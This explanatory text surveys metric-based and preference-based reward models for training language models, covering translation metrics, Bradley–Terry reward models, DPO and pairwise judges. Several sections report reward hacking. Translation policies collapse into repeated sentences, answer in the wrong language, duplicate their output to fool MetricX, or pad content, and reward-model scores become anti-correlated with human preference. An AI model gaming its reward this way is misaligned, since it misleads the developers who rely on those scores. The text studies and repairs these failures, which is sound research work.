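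Whether training on BLEURT failed depended on the translation direction. When translating into English, the model reached its highest BLEURT within 550 training steps, and COMET and UniTE rose too. When translating from English, BLEURT kept rising for 1,400 to 5,750 steps while the other metrics fell sharply. Training on BARTScore lowered the other metrics in all six directions. COMET and UniTE were more robust, and training on one tended to improve the other, but training on either lowered BLEU in every direction. For English to German, training on COMET lowered BLEU by 15%, or about four points. Some of that drop may reflect good translations that use different words than the reference, but we can't tell how much without human ratings.

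Training with BERTScore as the reward did no damage, but it also brought little gain and levelled off within 300 steps. The reward was safe mainly because the model soon stopped improving on it.

### Two causes and two repairs

Yan and colleagues trace the hotel review to skewed training data. The English–German corpus contains many nearly identical hotel reviews, such as "The room was clean and comfortable," so a model trained on it can easily produce another. BLEURT's training data also come from translation corpora, with many artificial examples added, so the same imbalance may have led BLEURT to give this kind of sentence high scores. Yan and colleagues did not retrain BLEURT on balanced data to confirm this.

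They attribute "Mallorca!" to the type of metric. BARTScore rewards text that a language model finds probable, and a simple word becomes highly probable once it has started repeating. When they used only the probability of the reference given the output, the model learned suffixes that it could attach to a correct translation without lowering the score.

Their first fix was to combine the minimum risk loss with the SFT loss, as Paulus and colleagues had done for summarization. With BLEURT as the reward and a weight of 0.4 or 0.6 on the minimum risk loss, the collapse disappeared. BLEU and BERTScore stayed roughly level, and the regression metrics improved.

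The other fix is a *metric ensemble*, a reward that combines several metrics. A bad output then earns a high reward only if it scores well on all of them, and the hotel review scores badly on both BERTScore and COMET. Combining BLEURT with BERTScore kept the word-level metrics nearly stable and clearly raised COMET and UniTE. Combining BLEURT with COMET raised COMET and UniTE by about 14.5%, or 7 points.

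Yan and colleagues also measured the variety of the outputs by their entropy, which is 11.55 bits if all 3,003 translations are different. It fell to 6.58 bits with BLEURT alone, the value for about 96 equally common sentences, but was 11.55 with either ensemble. The repeated sentences were therefore gone, but the only evidence that the translations had improved came from other automatic metrics. Two of these, COMET and UniTE, build on the same pretrained model, XLM-RoBERTa, and may share flaws that neither would reveal.

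### Language models trained on neural metrics

After DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025, several groups tried similar training for translation. *R1-T1* (2025) used the COMET score against a reference translation as the reward. *DeepTrans* (2025) argues that COMET is poorly calibrated as a training target and ineffective on literary text. Others removed the reference by using *quality estimation*, in which a metric scores the translation using only the source and the translation itself. COMETKiwi is the COMET metric that works this way.

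In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared BLEU, COMETKiwi and their sum as rewards. They trained Qwen2.5 models on 13,130 Chinese–English examples with GRPO and no KL penalty. The table gives English-to-Chinese results for the 7-billion-parameter model. None of the three rewards included XCOMET, another metric in the COMET family.

| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
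| None (starting policy) | 31.1 | 63.4 | 69.8 |
| BLEU | 40.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.1 | 72.1 | 79.4 |
| Sum of both | 41.0 | 69.4 | 76.4 |

The COMETKiwi reward lowered BLEU by 8 points, while the summed reward kept most of the COMETKiwi gain and had the highest BLEU. Reinforcement learning also beat SFT on the same data, with an XCOMET of 76.4 against 74.3, and did nearly as well without a chain of thought. Kiegeland and Kreutzer had found that SFT beat reinforcement learning, but they measured quality with BLEU. XCOMET is closely related to COMETKiwi, so it may favor models trained on that reward.

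*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) shows how much that relationship matters. The researchers generated 20 translations of each sentence and, without further training, used a metric to choose the one most similar to the rest. When they used COMET to choose English to Chinese translations, COMET rose by 1.2 points and both COMETKiwi and XCOMET by 0.7, while BLEU fell by 4.3. Comparisons with human scores showed that COMET overrated the translations it had helped to select. Improvement on a related metric is therefore weak evidence of better translation. Pombal and colleagues expect less distortion when a metric is used to train a model instead of to choose its outputs, but they did not test reinforcement learning.

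### New exploits without a reference

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) report the clearest failures in *Mending the Holes*. They wanted to improve translation for languages with few existing translations, so they used Google's MetricX for quality estimation. Their reward was the negative of the penalty MetricX predicts, which ranges from 0 to 25. After GRPO training on this reward alone, the 8-billion-parameter model LLaMAX3 wrote 92% of its translations in the wrong language. A KL penalty with β = 0.01 did not prevent this.

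MetricX cannot identify which language the user asked for. In one example, the task was to translate an English sentence about safety in gymnastics into Chinese. A Korean translation scored −2.36, and an English paraphrase scored −3.08. A Chinese version that added an invented clause about athletes concentrating on training scored better than both, at −2.05.

MetricX can also score a translation against a reference, which follows the translation in the same input. A much smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, exploited this by learning to write its translation twice in every output, so that MetricX treated the second copy as a perfectly matching reference. The larger models never did this.

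To close these loopholes, Liu and colleagues gave any output in the wrong language the minimum reward of −25. For all other outputs, they added 20 times a word-alignment score to the MetricX reward. This score is an F1 computed from the share of output words with a counterpart in the source and the share of source words with a counterpart in the output, so invented and omitted content both lower it. The table shows the effect of each part for LLaMAX3. Its last two columns cover translation out of the main test languages. spBLEU is BLEU computed on parts of words.

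| Reward | Wrong language | Length in tokens | spBLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX, language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX, language check, word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

The reference translations averaged 62 tokens, but with only the language check, the model padded its own. XCOMET reached its highest value while spBLEU fell below its starting value, so a developer who relied on XCOMET would have picked the padded version. Word alignment also needed safeguards. Copied source words align perfectly, so the team masked passages in another language before scoring. Raising the weight from 20 to 25 reduced validation spBLEU from 19.7 to 16.7.

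Padding also occurs with learned rewards other than MetricX. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to prefer GPT-4o's subtitle translations to those of a weaker model. The policy trained on this reward learned to add content that was not in the source. The reward kept rising, but GPT-4o's ratings of the translations improved at first and then got worse.

### What human raters found

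Human evaluation is rarer, but it supports some of the gains. Liu and colleagues asked people to compare translations from the repaired model and the starting policy. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, raters preferred the repaired model in 42% of cases and the starting policy in 24%, with the rest tied. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. The two models differed only in reinforcement learning, so these results are direct evidence for the combined reward, but they cover just two of the 1,414 language directions in the automatic tests.

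Human raters did not evaluate a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning: sampling 32 translations per sentence and using the one with the highest combined reward for supervised fine-tuning. In the automatic tests, this achieved about 70% of the spBLEU gain from reinforcement learning but only 36% of the XCOMET gain. Direct Quality Optimization, described in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, also learns from a quality estimation model, by treating its scores as preferences between translations. Its developers confirmed with human evaluation that it improved translations.

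Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger ensemble that combined MetricX with a model that marks individual errors, chrF, a judge of naturalness and a general reward model. Professional translators then marked errors in the outputs for ten language pairs. The 27-billion-parameter model did better than Gemma 3, its starting model, in seven pairs and about equally well in the two with German as the target. For English to Marathi, the error score fell from 4.7 to 3.1. But Google had also used SFT on translations selected by MetricX, and the human evaluation did not measure the effects of SFT and RL separately.

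Japanese-to-English translation got worse, with the error score rising from 11.6 to 13.4. Google attributes the increase to mistranslated names. Other kinds of error became less common. Chantal Amrhein and Rico Sennrich reported in 2022 that COMET was insensitive to wrong names and numbers. If the metrics in Google's ensemble share this weakness, combining them would not correct it.

Automatic scores can also be misleading when used to rank whole systems. At WMT25, the main annual translation competition, the organisers cautioned in their *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that automatic scores might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their outputs. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in that ranking for all but one language pair. When people rated the translations, it did considerably worse than the best systems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first (Kocmi,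 Artemova and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025).

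## Training a reward model on pairwise preferences

Unlike BLEURT and COMET, a reward model trained on pairwise preferences scores an output without a reference. The standard training method comes largely from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI's study of summarising Reddit posts. The paper's central formula is still the most commonly used, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

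### From a choice to a score

For each training example, the developer samples two outputs for a prompt and records which one a labeller chose.

The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model that has been through SFT. Such a model converts text into a list of numbers, its hidden representation, and a final layer turns this list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Developers replace that layer with a *scalar head*, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give one score. The list has 4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B, according to the survey by Liu, Shi and Sun, so the head needs only 4,096 weights, compared with seven billion parameters in the model. The head's weights start out random, and training adjusts them together with the rest of the network.

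The score comes from the last token, normally an end-of-text marker, because the network has read the whole output only at that point. The head's value at earlier tokens can be very different. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's work with open models and printed the value at each token of one summary. It was 0.65 at the end marker but negative at almost every earlier token, and as low as −7.04.

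To learn from choices, training needs a formula that connects scores with preferences. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers output A to output B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeller actually made:

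loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)

If the chosen output scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2, the difference is 1, the predicted preference is 73%, and the loss is 0.31. The table shows other cases. The last column gives the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly one training step pushes the two scores apart.

| Chosen minus rejected | Predicted probability of the choice | Loss | Push on the scores |
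|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Each pair's gradient is scaled by the probability that the reward model gave to the rejected response, so training concentrates on pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

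### Only differences have a meaning

A difference of one point means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring output. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so their absolute level has no meaning. If we add 100 to both scores in the example, they become 101.2 and 100.2, and the loss is still 0.31. The added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because each comparison is between outputs for the same prompt.

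The loss compares only outputs for the same prompt, so a score of 3 for a summary and 1 for a poem doesn't show that the summary is better. Because the network shares its parameters across prompts, it may well learn a roughly common baseline, but the loss doesn't enforce one. Differences in baseline between prompts don't affect GRPO or RLOO, but a developer who keeps every output scoring above 2 as training data may select certain prompts instead of good outputs. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero, which sets one constant for the whole dataset but doesn't fix the baseline for each prompt.

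The scale of the scores does matter, because doubling them all would change the predicted probabilities. It also changes the effect of the KL penalty. OpenAI's main runs used a KL coefficient of β = 0.05. If two outputs start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, then at the exact optimum for that β the higher-scoring one ends up about 485 million times as likely as the other, although labellers would prefer it only 73% of the time.

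### Summaries of Reddit posts

The study used Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summary, which also served as the reference. After filtering, 123,169 posts remained, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. The team trained GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters on these summaries using SFT. They then sampled summaries from the current policy, the SFT model and other sources, and asked labellers to compare them in pairs. They trained a reward model on the labellers' choices and used PPO to train the policy on the reward model's scores. The team repeated parts of this process as labels accumulated, and released 64,832 comparisons.

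Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers and checked their work throughout, because labellers in an earlier project had liked summaries that its researchers did not. On one subset of the comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%, so the labels were noisy, but much of the noise came from the difficulty of the task. On another subset, taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually collected only one label per pair, to cover more pairs.

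People preferred the trained 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times larger. Labellers preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries about 65% of the time, even after a correction for their greater length. This larger policy also wrote good summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles without any training on news, nearly matching a model of the same size trained with SFT on the news reference summaries.

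The comparison with SFT is uneven because the SFT models imitated whatever Reddit users had written, while the reward model drew on thousands of hours of paid work by trained labellers. A fairer test would have had labellers spend the same time writing good summaries for SFT, but Stiennon and colleagues could not afford it. Their result shows that training on preferences can make a policy's outputs better than the reference outputs, but not that collecting preferences is a better use of a labelling budget than collecting written summaries.

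The team also tested what the reward model had learned. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, while people who had not made the edits preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. It was less reliable on some other artificial flaws, scoring a post's title above the same title written twice only 58% of the time. The smaller reward model usually gave a reference summary a higher score when "What should I do?" was added at the end, even on a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, possibly because about two thirds of the training posts concerned relationships, where such a question often belongs.

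### Stronger optimisation, and ROUGE as the target

Stiennon and colleagues tested the effect of optimising against a reward model by training policies on an earlier version of theirs with progressively weaker KL penalties. With light optimisation, labellers liked the summaries more. As the penalty weakened further, the predicted preference kept rising while the actual preference fell, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with labellers' choices. Later work measured how this turning point depends on the sizes of the reward model and its training dataset.

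ROUGE had the same problem. The researchers sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post from the 1.3-billion-parameter SFT model and selected the best one using either ROUGE or one of three reward models. This best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores, so differences in scale between metrics don't affect it. The share of selected summaries that labellers preferred to the reference peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, with ROUGE than with any of the reward models. Böhm and colleagues had found a learned reward better than ROUGE, but their policy could only select sentences from an article, whereas this model wrote its own summaries.

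The table helps explain the result. It shows how often a labeller's choice between two summaries from the same model matched another labeller's choice, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model's choice, the summary with the higher ROUGE score, and the summary with the higher log-probability under the 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model.

| Source of both summaries | Another labeller | Reward model | ROUGE | Log-probability |
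|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, 1.3 billion | 69% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| SFT model, 6.7 billion | 71% | 70% | 57% | 54% |
| Policy trained on preferences, 6.7 billion | 60% | 62% | 50% | 47% |

On the best policy's summaries, ROUGE predicted labellers' preferences no better than chance, and log-probability did slightly worse. The reward model also became less accurate, but labellers agreed with each other less often too, presumably because the summaries were harder to tell apart. The reward model still matched labellers' choices about as often as labellers matched each other's.

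The reward model improved only gradually with more data or parameters. Doubling the number of comparisons raised its accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 1.8.

### Millions of pairs and AI labels

Developers now use far more comparisons, and AI models supply most of the labels in the largest collections. For example, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained on 26 million of them. People labelled a small part of the data under a strict protocol that let them use search engines and AI models but left the final judgement to them.

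The rest of the first stage ran in rounds. The software found the human-labelled pairs on which the current reward model was wrong or unsure. For each one, it retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unlabelled pool. Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with comparable human-labelled examples in their prompts. After about a million pairs, a second stage filtered and relabelled the remaining millions without human work.

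The loss was plain Bradley–Terry, as in 2020. The 8-billion-parameter version beat all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks, and the 0.6-billion-parameter version averaged 70.9, close to the 71.2 averaged by the same group's earlier 27-billion-parameter model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also compared that earlier model with variants that others had trained with modified losses, and none had a higher average. At least in this family of models, improving the data helped more than changing the loss. However, the benchmarks test whether a reward model picks the right output, not how well policies trained on it perform.

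A drawback of public collections is that most of their outputs come from models other than the policy being trained. In OpenAI's own labelling, by contrast, some of Stiennon and colleagues' pairs were *on-policy*, meaning that the policy being trained had written them. Such pairs train the reward model on the kind of text it will have to score. Paying people to label new on-policy pairs after every round is slow. An AI labeller can do it immediately, but the reward model then inherits that labeller's preferences.

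### Disagreement and circular preferences

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each output has one true score and that labellers' choices vary randomly around it. But labellers often have real reasons to disagree. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) examines pairs in OpenAI's dataset that many people had labelled. Twenty-two labellers split 11 to 11 over two summaries of a post about a road trip, while on another pair all 22 chose the same summary. The Bradley–Terry loss for the first pair is lowest when both summaries get equal scores, which is correct if everyone found them equally good. If half the labellers strongly preferred one summary and half the other, the scores should reflect that conflict, but a single number per summary can't represent it.

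Discarding contested pairs may not improve a reward model. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons: those with the most agreement, those with the least, a mixture of levels, and a random sample. The mixture gave the highest accuracy on held-out pairs and the low-agreement set the lowest. The training set also affected which qualities the reward model captured. The rank correlation with expert ratings of factual consistency was 0.75 for the model trained on the high-agreement set and 0.35 for the one trained on the mixture. For coherence, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.54, respectively.

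A single score also forces preferences to be consistent across pairs. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each pair's scores differ by 1. The scores of A and C therefore differ by 2, and the model predicts that people prefer A to C 88% of the time. A group's preferences may not be consistent in this way. Suppose one labeller ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can represent this cycle, so the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Liu, Shi and Sun describe methods that avoid the problem by dropping the score and training the policy directly on the probability that its outputs beat those of another policy.

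### Averaging over groups

When labellers fall into groups with different needs, the reward model combines their preferences by a rule that nobody chose. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks outputs by their *Borda count*, given unlimited data on all pairs and a reward model flexible enough to fit it. An output's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the average probability that a random labeller prefers it to a random alternative.

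The rule counts how many people prefer an output but not how much it matters to them. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the mention a slight nuisance, worth −1, while the other 20% value it at +10 (the values are invented here). On average, mentioning the grant is worth +1.2. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model scores the mention 1.39 points lower, and training removes it.

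Fitting the reward model more closely to the comparisons cannot solve this. If the grant were worth only +2 to low-income students, the average would be −0.4 and it would be better to leave the grant out, yet every labeller would make the same choices as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons. They also found that the learned ranking does match the average if the disagreement varies independently from output to output and has the same distribution for each. Random carelessness among labellers is therefore much less harmful than a systematic difference between groups.

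The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developer sampled. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equal-sized groups and three outputs, whose true rewards are as follows.

| Output | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Outputs 1 and 2 almost tie head to head. If output 3 makes up 2% of the samples, output 2 ranks first, as it does on average reward. At 4%, output 1 moves ahead even though nobody's preferences have changed, because it beats output 3 about 57% of the time and output 2 does so only 52%. In another of their examples, one group strongly favours long summaries, a second strongly favours short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium length. Medium-length summaries win narrowly, although their average reward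 is the lowest.

Mixed labelling standards have measurable effects in real data. Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons in which labellers chose the more helpful answer with others in which they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set of comparisons and on both together, then tested them on pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The reward model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the combined one in 25.1%.

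Other versions of the reward model predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single value. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined, so the method detected the mixture without labels identifying it. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its predicted range cut one version's preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

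Most other remedies require knowing who made each choice. Shirali and colleagues show that a partial correction is possible if the data record which pairs of comparisons came from the same person. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) develops reward models that adapt to individual users. Such methods can serve each group better, but a developer who wants one policy for everybody still has to decide how much weight to give each group.

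### The implicit reward of direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. It starts from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, which gives the best policy for a known reward. Solving that formula for the reward instead gives

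reward = β × log(probability now / probability at the start) + a constant for the prompt

The constant is hard to compute, but Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between rewards for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. DPO puts the remaining term into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of the scalar head's score and adjusts the policy directly. Suppose β = 0.1, and the chosen output has become 20 times as likely as at the start, while the rejected output has become half as likely. Their implicit rewards are 0.30 and −0.07, the predicted probability that the chosen output is preferred is 59%, and the loss is 0.53.

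Every policy trained this way can therefore serve as a reward model, with the log-ratio as its score. Researchers had noticed that these implicit reward models tend to rank new outputs less accurately than models with a scalar head. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates the cause by training both kinds from the same language models, with the same data and loss.

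The implicit model can evidently learn to judge outputs without learning to generate them, even though raising an output's score also makes the policy more likely to write it. Razin and colleagues tested whether this link makes the implicit model's job harder, using a task where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. The model had to identify routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. It judged 99.3% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the scalar head, but could not produce a single correct route.

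Their explanation is that the implicit reward depends on the exact words. A scalar head reads the hidden representation, which is similar for texts with similar meanings, so raising the score of "Yes, I agree" also tends to raise the score of "Absolutely". The implicit reward is computed from token probabilities, which must sum to one at each position. Making "Yes" more likely as the first word takes probability from other possible first words, including "Absolutely", which can lower the score of a good paraphrase.

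In a controlled experiment, scalar-head and implicit reward models learned to prefer four answers expressing agreement with a statement over four expressing disagreement. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the scalar head was still right every time, while the implicit reward was right about 2% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so training had made the implicit reward rank the paraphrases in the wrong order.

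The gap was smaller on real preference data, and in one case it reversed. The table gives average accuracy for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Trained on | Tested on | Scalar head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
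| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The scalar head did better on familiar content in new words, but the implicit reward did better when models trained on chat scored mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain the second result. During reinforcement learning, a reward model mostly scores new wordings of the kinds of answer it was trained on, so the scalar head is the safer choice.

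## Reward models that compare answers or reason before scoring

The reward models described so far learn from comparisons, but they score each output on its own, with one number from a scalar head. Developers have changed this in two ways, which many systems combine. A *generative reward model* is a language model that writes out its reasoning or a verdict before the training software reads off a score. A pairwise reward model reads two answers together and picks the better one.

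### Why single scores are noisy

A language model acting as a judge might give a short story 8 out of 10. *UniCreative* (2026), which describes a training method for creative writing, argues that such a score is ambiguous unless the judge has something fixed to compare the story with.

Noise in a judge's scores matters most when the outputs are similar. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models to plan trips and write research reports. As a policy improves, its outputs for one prompt become more alike, and the judge's scores bunch together in a range such as 0.8 to 0.9. In an example from training, repeated scores for the same output varied about as much as scores for different outputs. GRPO then divides by the spread of the group's scores, which magnifies this noise.

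Scoring two answers separately also introduces two errors. If the answers deserve 7.0 and 7.2, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the scores put them in the wrong order 39% of the time. Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, point out that a direct comparison is more reliable if its error is smaller than these two errors combined. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, they measured 4.5 times less noise for comparisons than for absolute scores. This analysis covers only random error, not systematic errors such as those of a judge that always favours the longer answer.

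Comparing answers doesn't help much when they are nearly tied. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested language-model judges on a spacecraft-landing game in which the true reward was known. When two attempts were almost equally good, the judges performed close to chance in every judging format.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

GRPO and RLOO need a numerical reward for each output. This can be the probability that the output beats a fixed reference output, or its average win rate against either the other samples for the same prompt or a set of reference outputs of increasing quality.

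Suppose a policy writes four answers with Bradley–Terry scores of 1, 0, 0 and −1, and the fixed reference scores 0. Later in training, all four answers' scores have risen by 4. The ladder has references at 0, 2 and 4. The table shows the rewards an accurate judge would give.

| Answer | Fixed reference, early | Fixed reference, late | Other samples, early and late | Ladder, early | Ladder, late |
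|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| B and C | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| D | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.65 |

With the fixed reference, the gap between A and B shrinks from 0.23 to 0.01, so an error of a few hundredths in the judge's estimate can reverse their order. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, all four late answers win about 91% of the time, and every advantage is then zero. Once the policy beats the reference every time, it learns nothing more from that prompt until the developer supplies a better reference.

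Win rates against other samples don't have this problem, because they depend only on the differences between the four answers. But these win rates always average 0.5, however good the answers are, so *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) warns that the reward curve doesn't reliably show whether training has converged. The ladder avoids both problems, as long as some of its references remain hard to beat.

### Fixed references and ladders in use

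The Chinese company StepFun used a generative reward model to train its open model *Step 3.5 Flash*, released in February 2026, on tasks without an automatic check. The reward model reasons about the policy's answer and a fixed reference, then outputs its confidence that the policy's answer wins. StepFun's software applies a length penalty and then converts the confidence into a Bradley–Terry win rate, which is the reward. If the confidence corresponds to a lead of 1 point, the reward is 0.73 without a length penalty, and a penalty of half a point would lower it to 0.62. Answers with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language get a reward of zero.

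StepFun trained this judge with reinforcement learning on preference pairs, starting from its own SFT model. It also used a second model to reduce the judge's training reward when a correct verdict rested on faulty reasoning. In a test of 200 training steps, this penalty improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark. The finished model scored 86.4% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench-v6, but that score reflects all of its training, including reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and not just the pairwise reward.

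*Tournament Style RL*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, scores each new answer against a ladder, a small set of reference answers of varying quality that the developer collects and ranks before training. The answer is compared with every reference, and its reward is the share of comparisons it wins. One wrong verdict changes the reward only slightly, and because the references stay the same throughout training, rewards from different stages are comparable. The method did better than existing approaches on four subjective tasks with two models, and people also preferred its outputs in blind comparisons.

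Zhao and colleagues tested how the choice of opponent affects training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using a reward of 1 if its answer beat the opponent's and 0 otherwise. Their adaptive version keeps a rating for each opponent, like the Elo ratings in chess, and tends to choose opponents rated close to the policy. The table gives AlpacaEval results after 500 training steps. In this benchmark, a judge model compares answers with GPT-4's. The last column adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers.

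| Reward | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 33.4% | 33.6% |
| Absolute score | 49.0% | 37.4% |
| Beat a 1.5-billion-parameter model | 37.6% | 35.7% |
| Beat a 14-billion-parameter model | 48.2% | 35.8% |
| Beat a 32-billion-parameter model | 51.2% | 35.6% |
| Beat an adaptive opponent | 51.2% | 38.0% |

Against the weakest opponent, the raw win rate had reached 38.5% after 100 steps and then stopped rising, as expected from the worked example. But the length-controlled results for the three fixed opponents are almost identical, so much of the apparent benefit of a stronger opponent may come from longer answers. The set-up may have contributed, because an answer got no reward if it was more than 300 words longer than the opponent's, so the length limit depended on the opponent. The adaptive version beat absolute scoring by only 0.6 points after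 length control, and the two used different reward models.

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the two formats more cleanly, using the same judge and the same 7,500 chat prompts for both. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 35.8 across the paper's benchmarks when trained with scores from 1 to 10, and 39.9 when trained with a win-or-loss reward against a GPT-4o answer. Qwen3-8B averaged 63.0 and 67.0 respectively. On the creative writing benchmark, however, the 1-to-10 score did slightly better with both models.

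A third version gave the judge written criteria for each prompt and asked for a single score. It averaged 40.1 and 67.1, about the same as the comparison version. The judge may just need a standard to score against, whether a reference answer or a list of criteria.

### Tournaments between samples

Comparing every pair in a group of eight outputs takes 28 comparisons, and the number grows with the square of the group size. Zhang and colleagues looked for tournament formats that need fewer comparisons. In their preferred format, the judge first compares each of seven sampled outputs with an eighth output, which the policy generated by greedy decoding. These results seed a knockout tournament, in which the top seed meets the bottom seed, so that the best outputs don't eliminate each other early. The table shows how policies trained with each format did on travel planning, measured by how often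 judge models preferred their plans to those of a strong closed model.

| Format | Comparisons for eight outputs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | none | 16.4% |
| Each output against the greedy one | 7 | 27.8% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

Seeding recovered nearly all the benefit of a full tournament with half the comparisons. On writing benchmarks, the seeded format averaged 80.3, against 73.6 for GRPO with single scores. The comparing judge also read the policy's reasoning and tool use, while the single-score judge read only the final answer, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of comparison alone.

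The method converts the final ranking into evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for first place to 0 for last. Eight nearly identical outputs therefore get the same set of rewards as eight very different ones. Since judges' accuracy is close to chance on near ties, this step brings back some of the noise Zhang and colleagues wanted to remove.

*Reasoning Arena* (2026) describes another way to reduce the number of comparisons. It compares each new output only with the best, median and worst of those that have already arrived. An output's raw win rate then depends partly on which outputs it was compared with, so the method fits Bradley–Terry scores to the results and uses those scores instead.

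### A reasoning model as reward model

In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues at Meta's FAIR lab tested whether a reward model improves when it reasons before scoring. They trained Qwen3-1.7B as the policy. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) also present the method in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*.

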